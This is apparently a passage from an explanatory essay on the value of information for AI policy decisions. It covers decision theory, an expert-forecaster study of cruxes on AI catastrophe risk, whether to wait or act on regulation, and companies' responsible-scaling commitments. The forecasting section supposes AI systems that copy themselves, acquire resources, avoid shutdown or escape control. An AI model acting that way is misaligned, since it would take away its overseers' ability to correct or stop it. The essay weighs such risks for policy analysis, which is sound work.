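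Σₖ maxⱼ *f*(*j*, *k*) ≥ maxⱼ Σₖ *f*(*j*, *k*)

The two sides are equal only if a single action is best after every result, in which case the study is worthless but harmless.

The theorem is about expected results, so a particular study can still mislead a government into a worse choice than it would have made without the study.

The proof also requires information to be free in a strong sense, meaning that learning it must not change the payoffs or affect which answer is true. Bradley and Steele (2016), in *Can Free Evidence Be Bad?*, note that a friend's offer to reveal the end of a novel is not free information, because knowing the end spoils the book. The decision-maker must also have a definite probability for each answer and revise it correctly. Any of these assumptions can fail in AI policy.

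### When other people react to the answer

One farmer's land does well in wet years and another's does well in dry years. Each harvests 100 sacks of corn in a good year and none in a bad one, and wet and dry years are equally likely. If they agree in advance to share, each is sure of 50 sacks. If a reliable forecast comes out before they agree, the farmer who expects a good year has no reason to share. Each farmer's average harvest is still 50 sacks, but each may end up with nothing.

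The economist Jack Hirshleifer analysed this kind of case in *The Private and Social Value of Information* (1971). He concluded that a community of people who dislike risk would pay an informed outsider to keep quiet until they had traded. The forecast is more useful if the farmers can plant something different in response, and one then has to weigh the better harvest against the lost insurance.

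An agreement to limit AI could fail in the same way. Two countries that don't know which of them will lead may both accept limits, because either could lose. Proof that one country was going to win would remove its reason to sign. Similarly, in Armstrong and colleagues' race model, teams that know more about their capabilities often take more risks.

A rival can also use the findings. Suppose a public study confirms that chip limits are working and identifies the shortage that makes them work. The restricted country may then spend more to end that shortage. If this reaction cuts the policy's gain from 100 to 40, perfect public information gives an expected value of 0.5 × 40 = 20, the same as no information. If the gain falls below 40, the government would have done better without the study. It could keep the findings secret, but then its allies and voters could not check them.

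People may also pay for too much research. In Hirshleifer's example, a horse race costs $100 to run, and knowing which horse is fastest is worth $5 to society. Each owner is convinced their own horse will win and expects to make $90 betting on it. Together they will pay for the race, although most of the money they hope to win would come from each other. For the same reason, a company's willingness to fund research into AI policy is a poor measure of that research's public value.

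### Research that does harm

Some research creates the danger it is meant to measure. OpenAI's retrained versions of gpt-oss were more likely to help with weapons than the model the company released, so if someone had stolen them, the experiment could have done harm whatever it found. A study's net value is its value minus this expected harm. If a study worth 14 units has a 5% chance of leaking something that does 300 units of harm, the expected harm is 15 units, so the study is not worth doing.

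The problem is harder when the only way to learn about a technology is to use it. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) distinguishes learning by scaling a technology up from learning by waiting. Scaling up may spread a dangerous technology irreversibly, while waiting delays its benefits. The paper recommends that regulators cap how fast a technology can grow and revise the cap as evidence comes in. In its model, such a cap gives the best worst-case guarantee when regulators don't know how a company learns or what it wants.

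Safety research can do harm even if nothing leaks. The online post *When is AI safety research harmful* argues that the people who decide whether to deploy an advanced AI will probably accept more risk than is good for the world, because they don't fully count the harm to others. Suppose a company will deploy a system if the risk of catastrophe is below 10%, but deployment is good for the world only if the risk is below 2%. Research that cuts the risk from 15% to 8% leads the company to deploy, and the world faces an 8% risk instead of none. This resembles the risk compensation in Stafford and colleagues' model, but it can happen without a rival.

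The argument fails if someone would have deployed the system anyway, because the research then only makes it safer. Whether safety research helps can therefore depend on how cautious developers are.

### Vague probabilities

Good's theorem can also fail for someone who has no definite probabilities. Bradley and Steele describe two urns of ten marbles each. Ten of the twenty marbles are black and ten are white, but nobody knows how they are divided between the urns. Someone tosses a fair coin to choose an urn, then draws a marble from it. A bet on black wins 3 or loses 1.

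Before the coin lands, the chance of black is exactly 0.5, because the two urns balance out, and the bet is worth 1. Suppose the gambler can learn which urn the coin selected. That urn could hold anywhere from zero to ten black marbles. A gambler who is unwilling to guess would then say that the chance of black is between 0 and 1 and that the bet is worth between −1 and 3.

Some cautious people judge each option by its lowest expected value, a rule called *gamma-maximin*. Before learning which urn it is, such a person would accept the bet and expect 1, but afterward they would refuse it and get 0. They would therefore pay up to 1 to avoid being told, even though the information is free.

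Bradley and Steele think it is irrational to pay to avoid free evidence, and they prefer a more permissive rule that never requires it. The gambler could also avoid the problem by treating all divisions of the marbles as equally likely, which would keep the chance of black at 0.5. But when experts disagree deeply about AI, it may be hard to justify choosing a single probability.

Iskandar shows that perfect information never has a negative value under gamma-maximin, so only partial information can have one. When people can't agree on one probability, Iskandar suggests calculating the value of information for every probability they consider reasonable. In the two-state model, if *p* could be anything from 0.3 to 0.6, perfect information is worth between 24 and 37.5. At every probability in that range, perfect information is worth buying if it costs less than 24, and no study is worth buying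 if it costs more than 37.5.

### Published estimates

Hardly anyone has published an estimate of the value of information for an AI policy decision. People have built informal models, with guesses for most of the inputs, of what a funder would gain from knowing when advanced AI will arrive. Forecasters have also scored questions by how much the answers would inform them. Wallsten argues that the analytical foundations for governing AI do not yet exist.

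A method exists for catastrophic risks in general. Barrett (2017), in *Value of GCR Information*, asks how much research could cost before it stopped improving the risk reduction per dollar. This avoids putting a price on preventing a global catastrophe, for which published estimates run from $10 billion to infinity. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the best known measure costs $100 million and cuts the yearly chance of catastrophe by one in a million, and that research would identify another measure that costs the same but cuts it by three in a million. At the first measure's rate, that larger reduction would cost $300 million, so the research is worth up to $200 million. In practice, one repeats the calculation many times, drawing the costs and probabilities at random from plausible ranges, and averages the results. Barrett lists AI as a possible future danger but applies the method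 to asteroids, comets and nuclear war.

In the closest recent work on AI, *Which AI Use Cases Deserve a Pilot?*, Srivastava (2026) proposes that companies calculate the expected value of sample information (EVSI) for each trial of an AI system and refuse to fund any trial whose EVSI is below its cost, unless there is another good reason to run it. For example, a company might test an AI agent that issues refunds in a "shadow run", where the agent processes cases but its decisions take no effect. The company learns how often the agent makes mistakes but not how much money it would save, so the run has an EVSI of zero for the question of savings. Srivastava's data are synthetic, and the examples involve only business decisions.

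Wallsten proposes a research institute for AI governance with about fourteen scholars and a budget of $12 million a year. As a rough illustration, suppose a year of its work produced a verdict on whether one policy would help or harm, when the policy was equally likely to do $10 billion of good or $6 billion of harm. The verdict would be worth nothing if it were right 62.5% of the time, but at 62.7% it would be worth $16 million, more than the institute's annual budget. At 80%, it would be worth $1.4 billion. With stakes this large, the cost of the research matters much less than whether the verdict is reliable enough to change the government's decision.

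## What did forecasters find when they looked for the deciding question?

Somebody has to choose a question before the value of information can be calculated. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute, an American organisation that studies prediction, tried to find the questions that divide people about AI. In its 2022 tournament, the median AI expert had put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 3%, while the median *superforecaster*, a generalist with an excellent record of predicting world events, had put it at 0.38%. Months of debate hardly changed either group's view. The institute followed up with an *adversarial collaboration*, in which opponents work together to agree on what evidence would change their minds.

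### Eight weeks of argument

For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues recruited two groups of 11. The "sceptics" were nine superforecasters and two experts who had put the chance of extinction by AI below 1% in the tournament. The "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject, all of whom the team expected to put the chance of an AI catastrophe above 10%. A catastrophe meant extinction, or a collapse that kept either the population below one million or annual world output below $1 trillion for at least a million years.

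In April and May 2023 the participants read, argued on a private forum and met in pairs on video calls, where each had to summarise the other's view. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. Together with the researchers they came up with about 250 possible cruxes, nearly all of which would have an answer by 2030. They spent ten minutes on each of the 33 most promising and about an hour on each of four longer questions, some of them reworked from the 33.

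| Chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 | Median at the start | Median at the end | Range at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

The arguments did little to produce even this small convergence. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, three of them because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4. Each group could summarise the other's best arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the remaining gap.

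Participants in adversarial collaborations in other fields also rarely adopt their opponents' views. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, a survey of scholars who had taken part in such collaborations, about 34% reported that beliefs had shifted, 24% reported no shift and 41% said it was complicated.

### How far one person expects to move

Rosenberg and colleagues scored each question in two ways. One score, *value of information*, measures how much a person expects the answer to change their forecast, based on the size and probability of each possible change. In decision theory, the quantity with the same name concerns the result of a choice rather than a change in beliefs.

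In the paper's hypothetical example, a concerned participant puts the risk of catastrophe at 25% and finds a question with a 20% chance of a "yes". A yes would lower the participant's forecast to 6.2%, and a no would raise it to 29.7%. The average of the two, weighted by their probabilities, is 0.2 × 6.2 + 0.8 × 29.7 = 25, the same as the starting forecast. The two must match, because anyone who expects the answer to lower their forecast on average should lower it now. The participant can still expect the forecast to move by 18.8 points after a yes or 4.7 after a no, a weighted average of 7.5 points.

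To judge whether that is a lot, Rosenberg and colleagues compare the question with an oracle that reveals whether the catastrophe will happen. On their logarithmic scale, the question is worth about 5% as much as the oracle. They chose a logarithmic scale because a move from 0.1% to 0.2% often matters more than one from 15% to 18%. The oracle would move the participant's forecast by 37.5 percentage points on average, and measured in percentage points, the question is worth 20% as much as the oracle.

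The example matches what the study found. For the median concerned participant, the best question on the list was worth 5.3% of the oracle, and for the median sceptic it was worth 9.5%. But people's best questions differed, and no question with an answer by 2030 was worth more than 2.5% of the oracle to the median member of either group. A question about very fast world economic growth by 2070 was worth 8.9% to the median concerned participant, but almost nothing to the median sceptic. The table gives the median answers to some of the questions about 2030, with the concerned group first in each cell. (Each median can come from a different person, so the columns don't average out exactly.)

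| Will this happen by 2030? | Chance of yes | Risk if yes | Risk if no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three of five named AI safety researchers halve their risk estimates | 20% / 3% | 6% / 0.10% | 32% / 0.10% |
| The median superforecaster puts the risk at 5% or more | 30% / 5% | 28% / 1% | 17% / 0.02% |
| Two major powers are formally at war for a year | 11.5% / 2% | 40% / 0.20% | 19% / 0.12% |
| Testers find that AI can copy itself, gain resources and avoid shutdown | 25% / 1% | 25% / 1% | 23% / 0.10% |
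| The US requires tests before AI systems are deployed | 80% / 10% | 21% / 0.10% | 21% / 0.10% |

Of the questions that would be answered by 2030, the most informative for each group was whether people like themselves would change their minds. If people whose reasoning they trust became more or less worried, participants would probably assume that good evidence had turned up. The question is a poor guide for research because it doesn't identify that evidence. The sceptics gave no weight to a change of mind among safety researchers.

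Several popular topics were nearly useless as cruxes. The questions about mandatory testing and whether American economic growth would average 4% a year to 2030 had no value of information for the median person in either group.

### How far two people expect to converge

The second measure, the *value of discrimination*, is how much closer two people's forecasts should be, on average, once they know the answer. It is negative if their forecasts should end up further apart. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated it for all 121 pairs of one sceptic and one concerned participant.

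The best shared question was whether METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models can make workable plans to copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down outside the laboratory. The median pair on this question were "Blake" and "Yael" (invented names).

| | Blake, sceptic | Yael, concerned | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
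| Chance of yes | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Risk now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| Risk if yes | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| Risk if no | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

Rosenberg and colleagues combine the two estimates of the chance of a yes into one, 22%, and report that the gap should shrink by 5.35%, from 22.7 points to 21.48. Weighting the two gaps in the table by that 22% gives 21.7 instead. The published figure appears to come from applying the percentage from the logarithmic scale to the gap in points. On either calculation, the best question in the study should reduce the 23-point disagreement by about one point.

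Yael and Blake would not agree that the gap should shrink. Yael puts the chance of a yes at 31.5%, which leaves the expected gap at 22.7 points. Blake puts it at 15%, which gives an expected gap of 20.9 points, because Blake thinks the tests will probably find nothing and that Yael will then worry less. Neither can expect their own forecast to change on average, so any convergence that either one expects has to come from the other person. A question can therefore be expected to bring two people together only if they disagree about how it will turn out.

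A yes would widen this pair's gap, since Yael would move up by far more than Blake. Most of the expected convergence between the two groups comes from the concerned group lowering its forecasts if testers find nothing. The median sceptic's forecast would rise from 0.1% to 1% after a yes, but the median sceptic gives a yes only a 1% chance.

Learning the answers to other questions should increase disagreement between the groups. For example, both groups think the five safety researchers probably will not become less worried. If they don't, the concerned participants will become more worried and most sceptics will not change their views, so learning the answer should increase the median pair's disagreement by about 10%.

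### Does a large disagreement rule out a strong crux?

Rosenberg and colleagues suggest that when people disagree a lot, probably no single question would do much to reduce the disagreement, because if there were one "they would already disagree less". This is plausible for people who have argued for years, since they would probably have noticed such a question. But a single question can still account for most of a large disagreement, as an example in the same report shows. Alice puts the risk of extinction at 1% and Bob at 40%. They agree that extinction is 90% likely if AI causes explosive economic growth by 2030 and very unlikely if it doesn't, but Alice gives the growth a 1% chance and Bob 44%. Learning whether the growth will happen would remove 99% of their disagreement.

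A crux that good would have required the groups in the study to disagree enormously about something due by 2030. If a sceptic puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.12% and accepts that some event would raise it to 90%, they can give that event a chance of at most 0.13%. A concerned participant who starts at 20% could give it 22%, about 170 times as much. On the METR question, the groups' median forecasts differed by a factor of 25. The groups also disagreed about what a yes would mean, since it would leave the concerned group's median forecast of catastrophe at 25% and the sceptics' at 1%. So the gap had at least two sources, what would happen by 2030 and what it would mean.

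The disagreement was partly about timing. Participants estimated the chance of a wider set of bad outcomes from AI, including the loss of half the population and very low human well-being.

| When one of the bad outcomes occurs | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Not in the next 1,000 years | 60% | 70% |

80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) highlights the sceptics' long-run worry as one of the project's thought-provoking conclusions. Sceptics and concerned participants both saw about a 90% chance that "powerful AI", which outperforms people in over 95% of economically relevant fields, would arrive by 2100. But the median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450,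 a difference that no test in 2030 can settle.

The groups also disagreed about what counts as evidence. Sceptics distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps and expected the world to change slowly, as it usually has. The concerned participants thought history is a weak guide to something smarter than people, except perhaps the history of what humans did to other large mammals. If this disagreement is the real source of the gap between the groups, a new fact about AI may narrow it only slightly. However, the study had only 22 participants, and many of the questions' rankings could have come out differently with another 22. *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2025) is a version of the study published in the journal *Risk Analysis*.

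### Asking for trees instead of single questions

Participants gave forecasts for one answer at a time, so the study cannot show how they would respond to several surprising answers together. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 77% if AI escapes control and governments fail to respond, and 1% otherwise. If the two events are independent and each has a 50% chance, the overall risk is 20%. Learning that AI has escaped control raises the risk to 39%, and learning that governments have also failed to respond raises it to 77%.

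The institute's other method can represent such combinations. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) asked experts to build a simplified network of forecasting questions leading to one "ultimate question", in which each branch shows how an answer would change the probabilities further along. The team interviewed 21 AI experts, and superforecasters then estimated how informative the resulting questions were. The questions due by 2030 were on average about nine times as informative as popular AI questions on public forecasting sites. This is a weak comparison because the sites' users had not chosen their questions for this purpose, but it suggests that better questions exist than the ones people usually debate.

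The ultimate question was whether AI will reduce the human population below 5,000 before 2100. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) posted this question and the four most informative earlier indicators on that public forecasting site, and asked for forecasts of the final outcome given each indicator.

*Conditional forecasting as model parameterization* recommends going further and comparing people's whole models. One person could put their own probabilities into another's breakdown of the problem and calculate the resulting forecast. If it is close to their original forecast, the two disagree about the inputs, which research might settle. If it is far off, they probably disagree about the structure, which a list of separate questions would not have revealed.

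### How the forecasters did on AI

The 2022 tournament now offers some evidence about whom to believe. The Forecasting Research Institute reports in *What did forecasters get right and wrong* that 38 of the tournament's 172 questions have known answers. The institute found in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* that the superforecasters and subject experts among the 169 participants did about equally well overall.

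Both groups underestimated AI progress. Longterm Wiki, an online reference work, reports that superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to the AI progress that occurred, and experts 24.6%. The median superforecaster expected an AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and the median expert in 2030. AI systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores in July 2025.

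This is stronger evidence against the sceptics' sense of timing than against the experts', but it doesn't measure how accurate the two groups in the 2023 project were. All 11 sceptics came from the tournament, while the researchers recruited the concerned group separately. The sceptics also didn't always expect less from AI. When the project asked whether AI would solve one of several famous mathematical problems by 2030, including the Millennium Prize problems, the median sceptic said 20% and the median concerned participant said 10%.

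According to the participants' own forecasts, a yes to that question should hardly change their views on catastrophe. The median sceptic put the risk at 0.12% if AI solved one of the problems and 0.10% if it did not. The concerned group put it at 20% if AI solved one and about 24% if it did not, so a yes would slightly reduce their concern. A sceptic who was badly wrong about the speed of progress can therefore still consistently believe that fast progress in mathematics is little evidence about extinction.

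People may not know how they would react, though. Concerned participants expected new AI policies to make little difference to their forecasts, yet three of them lowered their forecasts during the project because of political attention to AI. Answers also changed with more time. In ten-minute forecasts, the median concerned participant put the risk at 37% if AI caused two disasters of increasing size by 2030. After about an hour's thought on the same question, the median was 17%, below the group's starting forecast.

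### Agreeing on a policy without agreeing on the risk

Policies may still have a strong crux even though forecasters didn't find one for the risk. A forecast can take any value from 0 to 100%, but choosing a policy only requires knowing whether the probability is above or below the level at which the better choice changes. One sceptic saw no reason for the policy response to differ between a 1% and a 25% chance of AI killing 60% of humanity, because both were "too damn high".

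The sceptic's remark holds for precautions that would do little harm if they proved unnecessary, but not for drastic ones. Suppose a measure does 199 units of good if AI would otherwise kill most people, and 1 unit of harm if it would not. The switching probability is 1/200, or 0.5%, so both people should adopt the measure. If it instead does 80 units of good or 20 units of harm, the switching probability is 20%, and only the more worried person should adopt it.

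The same arithmetic shows which cruxes are worth pursuing. The hypothetical participant at 25% would move to 6.2% after a yes or 29.7% after a no. The participant would adopt the cheap measure in either case, so the answer is worth nothing for that choice. A yes would make the participant drop the drastic measure, avoiding an expected loss of 13.8 units. Since a yes has a 20% chance, the answer is worth about 2.8 units, against 15 for perfect information. A question worth 5% of the oracle for this person's beliefs is therefore worth 18% of perfect information for the drastic measure and nothing for the cheap one.

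A policy may also depend on something that has little to do with the total risk. Two people who put that risk at 1% and 25% could both support chip controls if the controls slow a rival's AI, and both oppose them if the controls speed it up. The question that decides their position would then be about chip factories, and a list of questions ranked by their effect on extinction forecasts would probably leave it out. The institute's result is good evidence that no single near-term question would resolve disagreement about AI risk, but weak evidence about any particular policy, because the participants were not looking for questions that would change a policy choice.

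### Forecasts that depend on a policy

To choose a policy, a government needs to know what would happen with it and without it. It can't tell from a single forecast of a 20% risk whether a law would reduce that risk to 10% or leave it unchanged. Two forecasts, one with the law and one without, come much closer to what it needs.

In 2025 the institute collected forecasts of this kind about biological risk. It surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters on the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert's answers were:

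| Condition | Risk per year |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems | 1.5% |
| The same, with mandatory screening of synthetic DNA orders and safeguards on AI models | 0.4% |

If the safeguards cause the whole difference between the last two rows, they prevent at least 1,100 deaths a year on average (1.1% of 100,000). Most of the experts expected AI to reach the capability level in those two rows only after 2030. Tests with SecureBio indicated that OpenAI's o3 model had already reached it in the spring of 2025, so those rows soon mattered more than the baseline.

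But a forecast for a world with a policy also reflects whatever led to the policy. Suppose there is a 30% chance that AI turns out to be visibly dangerous. A law would cut the risk of catastrophe from 20% to 15% if it does, and from 2% to 1% if it doesn't, so the law helps in both cases. But governments are more likely to pass it if they are frightened, so the chance that it passes is 80% if AI is visibly dangerous and 20% if it isn't.

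| | With the law | Without the law |
|---|---|---|
| Risk if AI is visibly dangerous | 15% | 20% |
| Risk if it is not | 1% | 2% |
| An accurate forecaster's answer, given that the law passes or fails | 9.8% | 3.7% |
| Risk if a coin toss decided whether the law passed | 5.2% | 7.4% |

An accurate forecaster would say that the risk is 9.8% if the law passes and 3.7% if it fails. The risk is higher with the law because the law passes mostly in worlds where AI has already become frightening. A minister who read the two numbers as the effect of the law would reject a law that helps in every case.

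Rosenberg and colleagues acknowledge this problem in their study. They asked for the risk "conditional on" an event, and most participants seem to have considered both the event's effect and what it would reveal about the world. The weak results for regulation are therefore hard to interpret. A participant who expected mandatory testing to reduce the risk, but also took its adoption as a sign of danger, could have reported no change.

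The participants disagreed about whether some signals pointed to higher or lower risk. Ten said that a year of world economic growth above 15% by 2070 would raise their estimate of the risk, eight said it would lower it, and four said it would make no difference. Some thought such growth would show that people could control powerful AI, and others thought it would show how powerful AI had become. They could hold either view without believing that growth itself causes or prevents a catastrophe.

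The biological study avoids part of the problem because its last two rows assume the same AI ability. A country that adopts both safeguards may still differ in other ways. The comparison overstates the safeguards' effect if the country also has better hospitals and a more competent government, and understates it if the country acted only after a near miss.

Researchers can ask forecasters to imagine that a coin toss decides whether the policy goes ahead, so that their answers estimate the policy's effect separately from whatever would have caused its adoption. Nobody can fully check these answers, because only one of the two choices will actually be made. Forecasters who have done well on ordinary questions may be no better than anyone else at this kind.

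## When is it better to wait, and when to act and correct?

A government that can't tell today whether a policy will help or harm may be able to tell next year. If it waits, it can use the answer, but it loses a year of benefit if the policy is good, and it may lose the chance to act at all. Whether to wait depends on how soon the answer will come, how much would be lost by waiting, and how fully the government could undo a mistake.

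### What waiting is worth

Economists first studied this problem in decisions about land. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered whether to develop a wilderness before anyone knows how much people will come to value it. Development can't be undone, so preserving the land keeps both options open. Preservation therefore has extra value if more information is coming, even to a decision-maker who doesn't mind risk. Economists call this *quasi-option value*, which the OECD defines as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment.

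Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, studied a plan for a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. He proved that planners who replace uncertain quantities with their averages make irreversible choices too often.

The two-state model shows why it can be a mistake to adopt a policy just because its expected value is positive. The policy produces a gain of 100 if the answer is yes and a loss of 60 if it is no, so at even odds adopting it now has an expected value of 20. Suppose the answer will arrive in a year, and waiting until then reduces the possible gain to 80. A government that waits will adopt the policy only if the answer is yes, so waiting has an expected value of 0.5 × 80 = 40, twice that of acting now.

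Waiting avoids a loss of 60 in half the cases, for an average gain of 30, and gives up a benefit of 20 in the other half, for an average loss of 10. Bernanke (1980), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, gives the corresponding rule for business, which is to make an irreversible investment only when deferring it costs more than the information is worth. In the example, acting now is better only if 20*p* is more than 60(1 − *p*), or *p* is above 0.75. Without the option of waiting, the threshold would be half that, 0.375. An official who compares "adopt now" only with "never adopt" will therefore go ahead at 0.5, which is Henry's mistake.

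*Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (1990) points out that most business investment can also wait and is hard to undo. The "option value" in Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck's standard 1994 book on such investments differs slightly from Arrow and Fisher's. *On option values in environmental and resource economics* (Traeger, 2014) explains that quasi-option value is what learning is worth to someone who waits, while the Dixit–Pindyck value is the net value of waiting. A government that waited a year and learned nothing would expect 0.5 × 80 − 0.5 × 60 = 10. Learning the answer raises this to 40, so the quasi-option value is 30. The Dixit–Pindyck value, the net gain over acting now, is only 20 because the delay itself reduces the expected benefit by 10.

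### When acting first is better

So far we have assumed that the government cannot undo a mistake. If it could repeal a bad policy after losing only 15, acting now would be worth 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 15 = 42.5, slightly more than waiting.

| Probability of yes | Act now, no way back | Wait a year | Act now, repeal if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −28 | 16 | 8 |
| 0.5 | 20 | 40 | 42.5 |
| 0.8 | 68 | 64 | 77 |

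If a measure is as likely to help as to harm, acting first is better as long as reversing a mistake costs less than 20. If the probability that the measure helps is only 0.2, waiting is better even though repeal costs little, because the government would probably have to repeal it.

Waiting also helps only if it produces an answer. If the chance that the answer arrives within the year is *r*, waiting is worth 40*r* + 10(1 − *r*), which beats acting irreversibly now only if *r* is above one third. A pause of 60 to 90 days, like the one Amodei proposes, is useful for learning only if testers can find out something important in that time.

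The chance to act may also disappear. If there is a 50% risk that a rival moves first or that political support for the policy collapses, waiting is worth 0.5 × 40 = 20, no more than acting at once. If the risk is any higher, acting now is better.

The clearest case for waiting is the publication of model weights, because nobody can recall them afterwards. A developer that holds weights back today can still publish them next month. In the meantime it can learn something from customers who pay for access, though not much about what people would do with copies they had retrained. Research can be irreversible too. *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024) assumes that "once we have learnt to build bombs, we will always know how to".

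With chips, it is harder to tell which choice keeps options open. The United States can refuse an export licence today and grant it next year, but it can't take back a chipmaking machine that a Chinese factory has installed. This favours refusing, though a refusal may also send customers to Huawei permanently. Supporters and opponents of the controls can therefore both argue that theirs is the cautious choice.

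Keeping options open may also require a government to do a lot now. A government with no inspectors and no legal right to see test results won't be able to respond next year, whatever it learns. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) argues that governments should avoid overregulating AI in the short term while quickly building the institutions, information channels and legal powers they may need. Building these takes years, so if governments start only once the risks are unmistakable, Winter and Bullock think "the decisive window for proportionate action will likely have closed".

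Their plan also depends on timing. Because it postpones most restrictions, it works only if the capacity is ready before the danger arrives. Someone who expects uncontrollable AI in two years and a competent regulator in five has reason to want even clumsy restrictions now.

### Learning by waiting or by using

The two-state model assumes that the answer arrives by itself. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) makes a similar assumption in a model of a whole economy. Each sector can keep an old technology that improves by 2% a year or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology has a 20% chance of leading to a disaster, after 20 years on average. Half of the sectors using it would then be unable to switch back and would suffer continuing damage worth one to five times their output.

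Every year without a disaster is mildly good news. The probability that one is coming falls from 20% to about 8% after 20 quiet years and 3% after 40. The best plan lets the least dangerous sectors switch first. Acemoglu and Lensman's formula gives these dates:

| Share of sectors using the new technology | It improves by 2.6% a year | It improves by 3.8% a year |
|---|---|---|
| First sectors | Year 18 | Year 9 |
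| Half | Year 35 | Year 48 |
| All | Year 43 | Year 59 |

Surprisingly, society should take longer to fully adopt the better technology. A more powerful technology does more damage when it goes wrong, and when growth is fast, most of the benefit lies so far in the future that a few years' delay hardly matters. If the damage would be smaller than the output, society should instead adopt the technology faster when it improves faster.

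The dates deserve little weight. The model discounts the future at 4% a year, so output growing at 3.8% is worth 500 times its first year's value, compared with 71 times for output growing at 2.6%. A slightly different discount rate would greatly change the right-hand column. The model also has the new technology start out no better than the old one, so there is little reason to adopt it early. The more robust result is that private firms switch too soon if they bear only part of the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest taxes, or a "regulatory sandbox" in which low-risk sectors choose freely while the law bars the new technology from high-risk ones until a set date.

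Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, objects to the assumption that time alone reveals the harm. Some harms may appear only when people use the technology, and then delay teaches nothing. His model has two periods. Suppose, with invented numbers, that full use brings 1 unit of benefit in each period and also does 3 units of damage if the technology is harmful, which has a probability of 30%. The second period counts for 90% as much as the first. The best level of use in the first period is then:

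| | Users can switch back | Users can't switch back |
|---|---|---|
| Only use reveals the harm | Full | About 59% |
| Time alone reveals the harm | Full | None |

In the right-hand column, the best policy for the same technology, with the same chance of harm, is either a ban or fairly wide use, depending on how people learn whether it is harmful. If only use reveals the harm and users can switch back, trying the technology can make sense even when the expected value of the first period is negative. At a 40% chance of harm, that expected value is −0.2, but the chance to continue if all goes well is worth 0.54.

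With AI, whether to wait or to act and correct depends on the harm. Testers can measure in a laboratory whether a model helps novices with virology, and a real-world trial could be a catastrophe, so it is sensible to wait for the tests. Laboratory tests can't show how chatbots affect schools. A school can usually stop using one, although Acemoglu and Lensman doubt that even this would be easy.

### Fixing the trigger in advance

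People who disagree about whether a danger is near may still agree on what to do if it arrives. An *if-then commitment* writes this down beforehand: if a model has a certain capability, certain safeguards must be in place, and the developer will delay the model if they aren't. Karnofsky (2024), in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, works through an example. (He helped to develop the idea, and is married to Anthropic's president.)

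The trigger, or "tripwire", is a model that could advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance, say over 10%, of making and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. This person has a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no deep expertise. Once a model can do this, the developer may offer it only in ways that reliably stop determined users from getting such advice, and must store the weights where terrorists are very unlikely to steal them. A developer that can't meet both conditions shouldn't keep the model.

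People who disagree about whether the capability will arrive can still sign this commitment. Those who think it is a year away expect the commitment to force real safeguards soon, while those who think it will never arrive expect to pay for little more than some tests. Under the commitment, testers also have a definite question to answer, and the company knows which safeguards to start building.

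Testing for the tripwire directly would mean asking novices to build a weapon. Researchers can instead give them harmless tasks of similar difficulty or, with less effort, ask the model questions that any competent adviser could answer. A model that fails these questions is probably safe, but one that passes may or may not be dangerous. Karnofsky therefore suggests a buffer, making the safeguards compulsory when a model comes near the tripwire.

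He is less definite about open weights. A developer could promise never to publish a model that crosses the tripwire, but he thinks some risks may justify restricting access to a company's own model but not giving up the benefits of an open one.

Karnofsky also expected voluntary promises to fail eventually under commercial pressure. He suggested that early promises include an "escape clause" that applies if a competitor without such commitments is close to building a more capable model.

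### What the companies did with their triggers

Anthropic published the first such framework in September 2023, and 11 other companies followed, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. PC Gamer quotes the original policy as requiring Anthropic to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures fell behind. According to Karnofsky, OpenAI's early framework barred the release of any model whose risk remained above "medium" after safeguards, and barred further development if the risk remained "critical".

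OpenAI loosened its rule first, saying in April 2025 that it would consider releasing a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one (Fortune, 2025). Karnofsky had proposed roughly this kind of escape clause, but it removes the safeguard during a race, when the safeguard is most useful.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the company's promise to pause. Firstpost reports that the company blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. In place of the promise, the policy provides for regular risk reports, outside reviews and a safety roadmap, and has an appendix on commitments related to competitors. GovAI thinks it is better to be honest about constraints than to retain a promise the company won't follow, but worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse.

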